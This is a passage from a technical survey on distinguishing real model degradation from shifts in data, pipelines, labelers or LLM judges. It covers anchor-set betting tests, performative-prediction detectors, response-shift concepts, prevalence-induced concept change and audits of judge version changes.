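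Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026) study in *TRACE* how well an updated model performs on the old data. In their example, a hospital's imaging model learns from another hospital's scanners and must not get worse for the first hospital's patients. They derive an upper limit on the change in loss, with separate terms for the shift in the data, the difference between the two models, and how far each model's loss on a sample may be from its true loss. Developers can estimate the difference between the models without labels by running both on the same new inputs and averaging the distance between their outputs. If the outputs barely differ, the update can't have changed the loss on those inputs much. A large difference could mean that the model got better or worse, and developers would need labels to tell which.

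Anjidani and colleagues assume that P(y|x) is the same at both dates. The four-way comparison allows it to change, but the labels must still follow one standard, meaning the criterion that reviewers apply. The same standard can give new answers when the world changes, as when a harmless nickname turns into an insult. But if the reviewers themselves grow stricter about sarcasm, both terms become unreliable. Suppose they now mark an extra 2% of messages as harmful, all of which January's assistant still passes. Its error on June's messages would be 12% even if senders had changed nothing. An assistant trained on the stricter labels would also seem to make extra mistakes on January's messages, which still have the old labels. To avoid this, the developers could mix the two months' messages, hide the dates and have one group of reviewers label them all.

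With 1,000 messages from each month, the standard error of the 2-point world term is about 1.4 points, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points takes about 7,800 messages from each month. The learner term is usually easier to estimate because both assistants classify the same messages.

The old model also has to be available. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models score school essays, and a provider withdrew one of the models partway through the study. Developers who rent a model may have no snapshot of the old version to run.

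### What the world term can contain

A positive world term doesn't show what changed in the world. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) further splits the change in a fixed model's performance into the effect of different inputs and the effect of different outcomes for similar inputs. Even then, the cause could be a fault in the software that records the data.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the database fails to match some users with their listening records and fills in zeros, which doesn't change their risk of leaving. The inputs can look the same in both cases.

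They simulated each problem and tried two ways of estimating the model's current F1 score, a measure of classification performance from 0 to 1, without new labels. One method assumed the subscribers had changed. Its average error was 0.01 when they had, but 0.16 when the fault was in the database. The other assumed only the recorded values had changed, and its error was 0.05 when that was true but 0.41 when the subscribers had changed. In both cases, the wrong assumption gave a worse estimate than assuming performance had stayed the same. When both problems occurred together, neither method beat the assumption of unchanged performance.

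Leest and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the steps of the data pipeline directly. They also note that the effects can interact, since a failed match may be damaging for one population but not another. If the message assistant's world term is large, its developers should check that June's messages reached the assistant intact before concluding that senders behave differently.

### Anchors for a judge that may change

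Many companies use one language model, the judge, to score the output of another. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) considers a monitor that raises an alarm when the judge's scores for a product fall. The product may have got worse, or the judge's provider may have changed the judge without telling anyone.

Li adds an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people labeled before monitoring began. At regular intervals, the current judge scores a randomly chosen anchor again. If y is the judge's score and h is the human label, both between 0 and 1, the gap statistic is

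g = (y − h + 1) / 2

The gap score equals 0.5 when the judge and the human agree, and it is higher when the judge is more generous than the human. The original judge doesn't have to agree with people perfectly, because Li records its average gap score, q₀, over the whole anchor set and looks for departures from that baseline.

A betting process decides when the departure is large enough. It starts with an imaginary fortune of 1 and bets on each anchor that the judge has become more generous, multiplying the fortune by

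e = 1 + λ(g − q₀)

The stake λ may depend only on earlier anchors and must be small enough that the fortune never becomes negative. A second betting process tests whether the judge has become stricter, using q₀ − g in place of g − q₀. If the judge hasn't changed, g averages q₀, so the bets are fair and the expected fortune stays at 1. The probability that the fortune ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100, so the developers can check after every anchor without raising the risk of a false alarm above that limit.

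Suppose q₀ is 0.5 and the judge becomes more generous by 0.1, which raises the average gap by 0.05. With a stake of 1, and ignoring random variation, each anchor multiplies the fortune by 1.05, so the fortune passes 100 after 95 anchors. In Li's main experiment, the judge rates five qualities and Li bets in both directions on each, so ten processes run at once. An alarm line of 100 for each process keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10%.

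An ordinary significance test doesn't have this property. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on an independent sample each week, would give at least one false alarm in 93% of years. Li tried the usual rolling test, which checks a window of recent gaps after every new observation. It raised alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing changed, compared with 3% for the betting process.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) applies a related sequential method to models that update themselves during use. It compares the average error of the successive versions, each on the data it received, with the original model's error on the original data. This controls false alarms even though both the model and the data can change. For the message assistant, however, it would test only for the total rise in error above 10%, without showing how much came from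 the world and how much from the learner.

### Who gets the blame

Anchors can do more than a general alarm because they don't involve the product. Their items and human labels are fixed, so only a change in the judge can shift the distribution of gaps. Li calls this one-way identification. If only the product changes, the probability of wrongly blaming the judge is at most 10% in Li's experiments, however long the monitoring lasts. The absence of an anchor alarm is much weaker evidence, since there may be too few anchors to reveal a change in the judge.

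A stricter judge can also set off the product alarm before enough anchors have accumulated. Li therefore waits for W items after a product alarm, a period called the guard window. If the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm or within the window, Li concludes that the judge changed. If no anchor alarm has come by the end of the window, Li concludes that the product changed. A longer window delays this second conclusion but reduces the number of times it is wrong.

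Li tested this on two datasets with human ratings, one of assistants' answers and one of summaries. Each run had 1,200 items, and any change came at item 300. The judge re-scored one of 200 anchors after every five items. In one test, a newer and slightly more generous model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. In another, the same judge received a stricter prompt, and the guard window was 300 items.

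| | Assistants' answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Stricter prompt attributed to the judge | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |
| False alarms without drift, rolling test | 75% | 67% |
| False alarms without drift, betting process | 3% | 3% |

On the assistants' answers, the method took a median of 498 items to detect the new version. It never attributed that change to the product in any run, but Li notes that this was partly guaranteed, because the new version gave higher scores and the product monitor reacts only to lower ones.

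The stricter prompt was a harder test because it could trigger both alarms. With a guard window of 50 items instead of 300, the method attributed only 91 of the 120 runs correctly. In half of these runs the product had also become worse, and Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict there too. This is reasonable because a changed judge makes the product alarm unreliable, but the developers would still have to find the fault in the product afterwards.

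The method often failed with smaller budgets. With 50 anchors and one re-scored every 20 items, it detected the new version in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. With the same budget, a larger artificial change on the assistants' answers usually set off the product alarm long before the anchor alarm, and the method attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. Fewer anchors can be enough to detect large changes in a judge if the judge scores all of them at each check. Sunkavalli found that re-scoring the same 20 essays caught four of five changes of model version, though detecting the smallest change would have required about 100 essays.

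### Anchors for a model that keeps learning

The same method can monitor the message assistant itself. The developers set aside some of January's reviewed messages and have each new version classify them again. In the table of error rates, this is the column for January's messages, where error rose from 10% to 17%. Because the messages stay the same, anchors can reveal the learner term but not the world term.

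Li's process reacts to any departure from the baseline, including an improvement. A learner is supposed to improve, so it makes more sense to bet only that its errors on the anchors have become more frequent. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, the alarm is raised when the fortune reaches 20. If error on the anchors rises from 10% to 17% and the stake is well chosen, this typically takes about 130 re-scored anchors. The developers know when they updated the assistant, so they could instead run all the anchors after each update. With 200 anchors, they would see 20 mistakes before the update and 34 after. The betting process is more useful when each score is expensive or when changes can happen without notice.

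The developers must keep the anchors out of training, or the assistant may memorise the answers and continue to do well on the anchors as it gets worse on similar messages. A milder form of this problem arises if the developers try several updates and always choose the one with the best anchor score. Reviewed messages are the assistant's main training material, so each one used as an anchor leaves one fewer for training.

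Anchors cover only the kinds of case that someone chose at the start, so a set from January contains no coded insults from June. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a similar problem, in which an unchanged judge agrees less with people because the cases have changed. Re-scoring fixed anchors wouldn't reveal this, since neither the judge nor the anchors have changed. Li also pools the anchors across topics, which makes a change confined to one topic harder to detect.

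An unrepresentative anchor set can also exaggerate a change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 as judges of research proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on their anchors, but by only 0.11 on a wider pool of proposals, where the difference could have been due to chance. They also found that an average can hide other changes in a judge's scale, such as a different ranking of the same items.

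The labels on the anchors can also become wrong. Suppose 10 of the 200 anchors are sarcastic insults that reviewers now consider harmless, for good reasons, and the assistant has learned to classify them as harmless too. Its error on the anchors rises by 5 percentage points, so a correct update looks like damage on the test. An assistant that had not learned the change would keep its good score.

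Li accepts that anchors can become outdated in this way and recommends relabeling them periodically by the current standard. The developers could have reviewers label the old anchors again without seeing the earlier labels. If the assistant now disagrees with the old labels but the reviewers still agree with them, an update probably caused the change. If both now differ from the old labels in the same way, the assistant has probably followed the reviewers. This doesn't show whether the reviewers were right to change, and if they weren't, the new labels would build their mistake into the baseline. If the developers keep both sets of labels, they can at least see how much of a change in score comes from relabeling.

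### When the learner changes its own data

The learner can cause part of the world term, since senders adapt to the assistant's verdicts. Stored messages can't show how large that part is, because a different assistant would have received different messages.

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for such settings in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have lower error on that model's D(θ), so retraining on this data leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have lower error when each is tested on the data that results from its own deployment.

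A stable model isn't always optimal. Suppose the developers can choose between two assistants, A and B, with these error rates:

| | Messages sent while A is in use | Messages sent while B is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 15% | 8% |
| Assistant B | 20% | 10% |

B is optimal, because its error in use is 10% and A's is 15%. But if the developers start with B and retrain on the messages they receive, they switch to A, which looks better on those messages. Senders then adapt to A, and its error rises to 15%. Further retraining keeps A, because B would do even worse on the new messages. Someone reading the world term would think that the messages had become harder for outside reasons, although the switch caused the change.

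*When Predictions Shape Reality* distinguishes two ways a deployed model can cause drift. The model may change only which inputs arrive, or it may change the relation between inputs and outcomes. Researchers have developed a detector for each.

### The checkerboard detector

In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues look for changes in which inputs arrive. Their detector temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern:

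1. It divides the range of one feature into bands of equal width and gives neighbouring bands opposite predictions, regardless of the true class. After a set number of instances, called the trial length, it swaps the predictions.
2. In each trial, it compares a window of instances at the start with one at the end. For each class, it measures how the density of correctly predicted instances changed, and does the same for incorrectly predicted ones.
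3. After all the trials, a statistical test compares the two groups of changes. A significant difference suggests that the predictions affect which instances arrive.

For example, a lender could approve small loans and refuse large ones for 1,000 applications, then do the reverse for the next 1,000. If people apply for whatever the lender has been approving, applications for small loans will become more common in the first batch and applications for large loans in the second. A recession could also change the mix, but its effect is unlikely to reverse each time the lender swaps the rule.

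Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real dataset with known performative drift, so they simulated streams of 100,000 instances. In most of them, a certain prediction made similar instances more common. The detector did better when this feedback was stronger and when trials were longer. In separate runs where the feedback made similar instances rarer, it detected the weakest feedback in 4% of runs, feedback ten times stronger in 50%, and the two strongest levels in 94% or more. Without any feedback, it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment, despite a 1% significance level, so one alarm is fairly weak evidence.

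The checkerboard method was also compared with two ordinary drift detectors, ADWIN and DDM. When ADWIN monitored a stream with a classifier that caused feedback, it detected performative drift at all but the lowest strength, which was better than the checkerboard method did. However, ADWIN would also raise an alarm for drift with an outside cause. DDM failed in every case because the feedback in these streams could reduce the classifier's error.

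The checkerboard usually worked despite outside drift, but it failed when sudden changes came more often than the swaps. A group of instances that moves from one band to the next within a trial can also cause a false alarm or hide real feedback. With simulated feedback on loan and water-quality data, detection was almost perfect at all but the lowest feedback strength. Very rare classes were a problem, and the detector found no feedback at any strength on card-payment data, where only 0.172% of payments were fraudulent.

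For the message assistant, the checkerboard's most serious limitation is that it may miss feedback that has already stabilized the data. In one experiment, the detector shared the stream with a classifier that caused feedback of its own. Detection fell from 100% when the checkerboard made every prediction to 58% when the classifier made a quarter of them, and to 4% when the classifier made half. The classifier had quickly brought the data to a stable state, leaving no further drift to detect. If senders finished adapting to the assistant months ago, the checkerboard could miss the assistant's influence even though it still shapes every message.

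The detector also has to make wrong predictions on purpose. A shop may be willing to recommend some unsuitable products for a while, but the developers of the message assistant would have to let through insults and block harmless messages. They could limit the harm by using only a small share of the traffic, but that would make detection harder.

### Testing whether a verdict changes the outcome

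*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) presents a later detector for predictions that change the outcomes they predict. For example, a lender that refuses a firm credit may help bankrupt it. Comparing refused firms with accepted ones wouldn't show this, because a sensible lender refuses the riskier firms. The method, Outcome Performativity A/B Detection, assigns each prediction by a virtual coin toss, so any initial differences between the two groups are due to chance. A chi-squared test then checks whether the groups' outcomes differ.

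If a₀ and a₁ are the probabilities of the outcome after each prediction, and s is their sum, the method needs about

N = 3.841 × (2s − s²) / (2(a₀ − a₁)²)

cases in each group at the 5% significance level. The developers of the message assistant could use this to find out whether its verdicts influence the reviewers. They would attach a random verdict to each message and compare the reviewers' labels. Suppose reviewers mark 10% of messages as harmful when the attached verdict is "harmless" and 15% when it is "harmful". The formula gives 336 messages per group. At that size, though, the expected result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the influence about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about twice as many messages. For a smaller influence, from 10% to 11%, the formula already gives about 7,200 per group.

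Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the available number of cases. In medicine or lending, random predictions can be costly or unethical, so some effects may remain undetectable in practice. The reviewer experiment is easier to justify because the developers can run it on messages that have already been dealt with.

The case study used data from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had randomly placed some recommendations on the left, centre or right of the page. It treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. A position on a page isn't really a prediction, so the study is better evidence that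 the method works on real records than that predictions often change outcomes.

The method compares averages, so it can miss opposite effects that cancel out. If some reviewers follow the attached verdict and others react against it, the average label may not change. The method also depends on reliable labels and on outcomes that arrive soon enough to be counted. A short experiment couldn't rule out a slow influence on what reviewers or users value.

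### Which test reveals which change

A change in the right answers and a change in the judge's standard remain the hardest to tell apart, because none of these tests shows whether new labels are correct. In the table, "judge" means any labeler, human or not, and the last column covers both the checkerboard and the coin-toss method.

| Source of change | Snapshots on old and new data | Anchor set | Imposed or random predictions |
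|---|---|---|---|
| Outside causes change the inputs | World term, if the old model's error changes | Not visible | Usually no alarm, but rapid changes can mislead the checkerboard |
| The right answers change | World term, if the new labels follow the change | Looks like a fault once the learner or judge adapts | Usually no alarm |
| The data pipeline breaks | World term | Visible only if the anchors pass through the pipeline | Usually no alarm |
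| An update damages the learner | Learner term | Visible on cases like the anchors | Not visible, because the test replaces the model's predictions |
| The judge's standard changes | Distorts both terms | Visible if the judge scores the anchors again | Usually no alarm |
| The model's verdicts change the inputs | World term, with the cause hidden | Not visible | Checkerboard, if the feedback is strong and hasn't settled |
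| The model's verdicts change outcomes or labels | Can affect both terms, with the cause hidden | Not visible in the outcomes themselves | Coin-toss method, with enough cases |

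## When the evaluator's standard changes

If the message assistant's reviewers start giving different labels, the messages may have changed, or the reviewers may be applying a different standard. Psychologists have long had the same problem with questionnaires. When people give higher ratings after a training course, the ratings alone don't show whether the course improved anything or only changed how people use the scale.

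### Three kinds of change in a rating

In 1976 Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager, who studied attempts to improve organisations, distinguished three ways a rating can change. Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein quote their definitions in *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change* (1984). In alpha change, the thing rated changes while the scale and the concept stay the same. In beta change, the rater recalibrates the scale, so the same number stands for a different level. Gamma change is a "redefinition or reconceptualization of some domain", so the rater now has a different concept in mind.

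Suppose someone rates their own cooking out of 10 every year. Alpha change occurs if they practise, their meals get better, and their rating rises from 5 to 7. Beta change occurs if they then eat at several excellent restaurants and lower their rating of the same meals from 7 to 5, because their standard for a 7 has risen. Gamma change occurs if they used to think good cooking meant elaborate dishes but, now that they have children, think it means healthy meals that are ready on time. The old and new ratings then measure different things, so the difference between them shows little about whether their cooking has improved.

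Researchers usually look for gamma change in the pattern of answers across many questions. If answers about two aspects of a course stop rising and falling together, the questions may now mean something different to the students. Schmitt and colleagues compared three detection methods on 110 students, who rated their instructor early in the term and again just before or just after the first exam. Two of the methods led to similar conclusions, but the third did not. There may have been little change to detect, since an exam is a fairly mild event. Schmitt and colleagues concluded that researchers needed much more experience with all three methods before they could say what a detected beta or gamma change meant in practice.

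### Response shift

Health researchers often have to ask patients whether a treatment made their lives better. They call a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation response shift. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to beta and gamma change and to similar work in education. The usual definition has three parts: recalibration, a change in the person's internal standards; reprioritization, a change in what matters to them; and reconceptualization, a change in what they take the question to be about. Recalibration corresponds to beta change and reconceptualization to gamma change.

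The then-test is one way to detect recalibration. After treatment, patients rate their present state and re-rate their state before treatment. Suppose a patient rated their energy at 6 both before and after treatment, which looks like no change, but now rates the earlier state at 4. Researchers using the test count the original rating minus the re-rating, which is 2, as recalibration. They count the present rating minus the re-rating, also 2, as real improvement.

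The then-test depends on people remembering their earlier state accurately. In the study by Schmitt and colleagues, students remembered the start of the course more favourably than they had rated it at the time. The then-test counts that difference as recalibration, but the students may have misremembered. The message assistant's developers can avoid this problem by having the reviewers relabel January's messages.

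Ubel, Peeters and Smith (2010), in *Abandoning the language of "response shift"*, objected that the term covers both measurement error, as when a patient uses the scale differently, and real change in quality of life, as when a patient adapts to a disability and becomes happier. They proposed speaking of scale recalibration and adaptation instead.

Under a definition by Oort and colleagues, which Sébille and colleagues adopt alongside the usual one, a response shift requires a gap between the observed change in the score and the change in what the score is meant to measure. If a patient adapts, feels better and reports it accurately, the score and what it is meant to measure change together, so there is no response shift. When there is a gap, researchers must still rule out other explanations before concluding that a response shift occurred.

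This reply works well for recalibration but is less decisive when priorities change. Some questionnaires let patients choose the areas of life that matter to them, rate each one, and divide 100 points of importance among them. Suppose a patient rates mobility at 20 out of 100 and friendships at 80. With 60 points on mobility and 40 on friendships, the overall score is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 44. If the patient later puts 30 points on mobility and 70 on friendships, the score rises to 62, although neither rating has changed. The rise is real if the score is meant to show how well life is going by the patient's own priorities, but misleading if it is meant to compare the patient's condition at two dates by one set of priorities. The objection is therefore right that researchers must say what they are trying to measure before calling a change an error.

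### Categories that widen when cases become rare

People's standards can shift within an hour of work. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw the same mix throughout did not change how they judged the dots.

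The effect persisted when the experimenters warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told people to be consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common, the category of blue narrowed. Levari and colleagues found the same widening with threatening faces. In their last study, people acted as an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

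*‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar but small effect among 138 students who judged whether short descriptions of behaviour were signs of mental illness. The result was only just significant (p = 0.02), and the researchers estimated that a study of this size had about a 65% chance of detecting such an effect, so the finding needs replication.

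Other experiments find the opposite. People who search for weapons in simulated airport X-rays miss a larger share of them when weapons are rare, mostly because they become less willing to call an ambiguous item a weapon. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that feedback explained the difference, since participants in Levari's earlier study never learned whether their answers were right. They had 51 people judge coloured dots both with and without feedback after each answer, while the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. The range of colours people called blue widened without feedback, as in the earlier study, but narrowed with feedback.

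They suggest that people correct for whatever they can observe. Suppose someone misjudges 20% of the blue dots and 20% of the others:

| Out of 100 dots | 50 are blue | 10 are blue |
|---|---|---|
| Blue dots missed | 10 | 2 |
| Other dots called blue | 10 | 18 |
| Total "blue" answers | 50 | 26 |

With feedback, the person notices that nearly all their mistakes now come from wrongly calling dots blue, and becomes more reluctant to say "blue". Without feedback, they notice only that they are saying "blue" half as often as before. They may take this as a sign that they have become too strict and start saying it more.

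Signal detection theory separates such a shift from a change in ability. If H is the share of real targets that a person reports and F is the share of non-targets they wrongly report, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. The sensitivity d′ shows how well the person tells targets from non-targets, and the criterion c shows how reluctant they are to report one. Someone with H = 80% and F = 20% has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. If they become more cautious, H might fall to 69% and F to 12%, which raises c to 0.34 and leaves d′ almost the same. In the dot experiment, c moved in opposite directions with and without feedback, while d′ stayed about the same.

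*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, supports the narrowing effect in visual search, where people look for a target among other items. When targets were rare, people were more cautious by about 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in sensitivity. Feedback after every trial increased this shift by about 0.97 compared with no feedback, though the interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average of 1.8 may be too high. The results also imply that people become somewhat more cautious in search tasks even without feedback, so removing feedback doesn't always widen a category.

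In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) had people look for abnormal blood cells, a task closer to real work. With feedback, novices and medical experts both became more cautious about calling a cell abnormal when abnormal cells were rare, though the experts changed less. Without feedback, there was little or no shift in either direction. They observe that in earlier experiments, widening was most consistent when people got no feedback, didn't know how common the targets were, and had no clear standard for what counted as one.

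Two of these conditions probably hold for the message assistant's reviewers: nobody tells them whether a verdict was right, and harm has no sharp boundary. If the assistant blocks most harmful messages before the reviewers see them, the reviewers will rarely see one and may start marking milder messages as harmful. The assistant would learn this wider category and block those messages too, which could lead the reviewers to widen it further. None of the experiments here tested such a loop, and written guidelines might slow it. Reviewers who know that harmful messages are rare might instead become more cautious about marking messages as harmful. Feedback wouldn't necessarily keep their standard stable, since in the experiments it moved the standard in the opposite direction. It also requires someone who already knows the right answer.

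### Criteria that depend on the answers graded

Standards can also change because people learn what they want by grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed nine practitioners using a tool that helps build automatic checks for a language model's output. The model had to extract named entities from tweets. The practitioners marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool chose checks that agreed with their marks. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, an effect Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

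The drift took two forms, and the same five practitioners showed both. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most were. One practitioner twice gave a bad mark to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier marks.

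Reinterpreting a standard this way can make a model look better without changing it. Suppose 40 of 100 outputs contain at least one entity that isn't a proper noun, but such entities are the majority in only 10. If the evaluator goes from requiring that all entities be proper nouns to requiring that most be, the failure rate for the same outputs falls from 40% to 10%. An error monitor that received these marks would register a large improvement.

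Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would let the criteria settle, because the practitioners were adapting them to the outputs they saw. A new model produces different outputs, which may prompt new criteria. They compare this to courts, whose standards continue to develop as new cases arrive. One study of nine people can't show how common the problem is, but Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, found criteria drift again in nutrition and maths teaching. They had experts, ordinary users and language models write criteria before and after seeing a model's answers. Afterwards, all three groups wrote criteria about features explicitly present in the answers, so their lists became more alike. Agreement among evaluators who have seen the same outputs may therefore come partly from the outputs themselves. Szymanski and colleagues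 also warn that criteria written by models in this way can fit flawed answers too closely.

### Three ways a model judge can change

With a model judge, researchers can keep every item fixed and replace only the judge. Zhang and Yang, whose comparison of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 showed that anchors can exaggerate a shift, describe a judge's score for an item x as

s = g(w · z + b)

Here z is a list of the judge's assessments of x on criteria such as soundness and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, b is an offset, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into a score.

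Suppose a judge gives soundness a weight of 0.75 and novelty 0.25, with no offset. The last three columns show one change each:

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Original score | Offset raised by 1 | Weights swapped | g almost flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Raising the offset adds 1 to every score and keeps the order the same, so the user can recalibrate by subtracting 1. Swapping the weights changes the order. No formula applied to the old scores can reproduce the new ones, because A and C both had 7 and now have 5 and 7. The user has to rescore the proposals with the new judge or keep the old judge. When g is almost flat, the scores no longer distinguish good proposals from bad ones, so the user should not use the new judge.

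Zhang and Yang tested three replacements on research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions. They used 48 proposals as anchors, including 12 clean and 12 flawed ones, and another 300 as a pool. The table gives agreement in order as Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two judges rank everything identically and 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
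|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift on the pool, in SDs | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Agreement in order | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Pairs tied under the new judge | 18% | 26% | 86% |

Qwen's scores shifted mostly because the zero point of its scale moved, and the shift was almost the same on the anchors (0.31). Recalibration could correct much of the average shift, but it helped little with individual proposals. Even a linear map fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in how much the proposals' scores changed.

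Gemma's average shift was small, but its ranking of the proposals changed. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on proposals that human reviewers had rated poorly and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highly. Its scores also agreed with the human reviewers' soundness scores better than those of any of the other five judges, so a change in ranking can be an improvement.

The new version of Mistral lost resolution, giving 93% of the pool the same score, so its shift toward leniency means little. Its explanations were still specific to each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it listed more for flawed anchors than for clean ones, so the failure was in turning its assessment into a number. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning restored some of the spread in its scores, and the same model's scores didn't bunch together this way when it reviewed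 code. Loss of resolution therefore depends on the prompt and the task as well as the model.

The 59% replacement for Mistral is close to the roughly 70% expected from a purely random new selection, so the two Mistral selections had little in common. But when the old Mistral scored the pool twice, 38% of its own top 30% changed. Zhang and Yang compared each replacement with this kind of random variation and estimated that the new version added 12 percentage points of change for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. The Mistral estimate implies a total replacement of about 34% instead of 59%. With so many tied scores, the selection may depend heavily on how the program breaks ties.

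### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on a small set of anchors before using it. The set should include items known to be good and items known to be flawed, from the same field as the judge's real work. Old and new judges score the anchors several times, for a total of about 200 calls, and the user asks three questions in order:

1. Has the score lost resolution? If more than half the anchors get the same score, or the averages for clean and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart, withhold the new judge.
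2. Has the order changed? If the two versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself on a second pass, rescore everything or keep the old judge.
3. Has the origin moved? If the versions disagree about whether more than 10% of the anchors pass, recalibrate.

The order of the questions matters because recalibration can hide the other problems. For example, it can make a collapsed judge's average look right while its scores still carry almost no information.

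They later tried the audit on two pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors, while DeepSeek's larger model was more lenient than its smaller one by 0.42. The audit recommended recalibration both times. They checked the recommendation for the GPT pair on 220 other proposals. The two versions reached different pass-or-fail decisions on 33% of them, and recalibration reduced this to 19%.

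This supports the questions about resolution and origin more than the question about order, for which they had set no threshold in these two tests. Taken literally, the second rule would also have required rescoring in every replacement where they measured how well each version agreed with itself, including the Qwen and GPT replacements. A user who applied the three questions strictly would therefore rarely reach the third. A small change in order may be tolerable if few items cross the pass mark, but the user has to decide how much change to accept.

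### Why a new order need not mean a new concept

It is tempting to match a moved origin with beta change and a new order with gamma change. The origin does match beta change fairly well, although beta change also includes stretching or compressing part of a scale. The match between order and gamma change is much weaker:

| What changes | 1976 term | Response-shift term | In the judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
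| The item itself | Alpha | Change in the target | Ruled out, because the items are fixed |
| How levels become numbers | Beta | Recalibration | Origin, or a new shape of g that keeps the order |
| How much each criterion counts | No separate term | Reprioritization | Order |
| What the criteria mean | Gamma | Reconceptualization | Outside the model, but may look like a change in order |
| Whether scores still distinguish items | No term | No term | Resolution |

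A change in order beyond random variation shows that recalibrating a single scale can't explain the difference, but it doesn't show why the order changed. The new judge may weigh novelty more heavily while meaning the same thing by novelty and soundness, or it may notice a flaw that the old judge missed. Similarly, two doctors who use the same definition of a fracture will rank some X-rays differently if one has better eyesight.

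Zhang and Yang assume in their model that both versions make the same assessments z and differ only in how they combine them, so the mathematics can't show whether the assessments themselves changed. To look for evidence, they had another language model compare the two versions' written explanations. Among proposals whose score moved by at least one point, the explanations were the same in substance for 46% with Qwen, 19% with Gemma and 16% with Mistral. For Gemma and Mistral, most large changes in score came with a change in the defects cited, which suggests that the versions often assessed the proposals differently. However, the coding relied on one model that nobody had checked against human coders, and a written explanation may not reflect how the judge reached its score. Citing different defects could also mean either that the new judge has a different idea of quality or only that it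 reads more carefully.

Another experiment tested whether the gap arose because one version had more information about the proposals. Giving both versions the same list of facts about each proposal barely reduced the gap, and irrelevant facts in the same format reduced it at least as much. But the lists covered only about 5% of the flaws that human reviewers identified, so the versions could still have differed in which flaws they detected. Zhang and Yang say that estimating the change in the weights on the criteria would require editing one criterion at a time and comparing the effect with that of irrelevant edits, which they have not yet done.

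The meaning of a score can also change without changing how proposals rank. If each proposal in a set scored the same for soundness as for novelty, swapping the two weights would leave every total the same. The change would appear only when a proposal with unequal scores arrived, such as one that was sound but unoriginal.

The widening of "blue" shows why verdicts alone are ambiguous. On a single range of colours, it looks like recalibration, because the cut-off moved and people could still tell the colours apart as well as before. Levari and colleagues call it concept change because the category came to include new cases. The learned concept changed, but that doesn't imply that anyone changed their definition of blue.

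### Error against a moving standard

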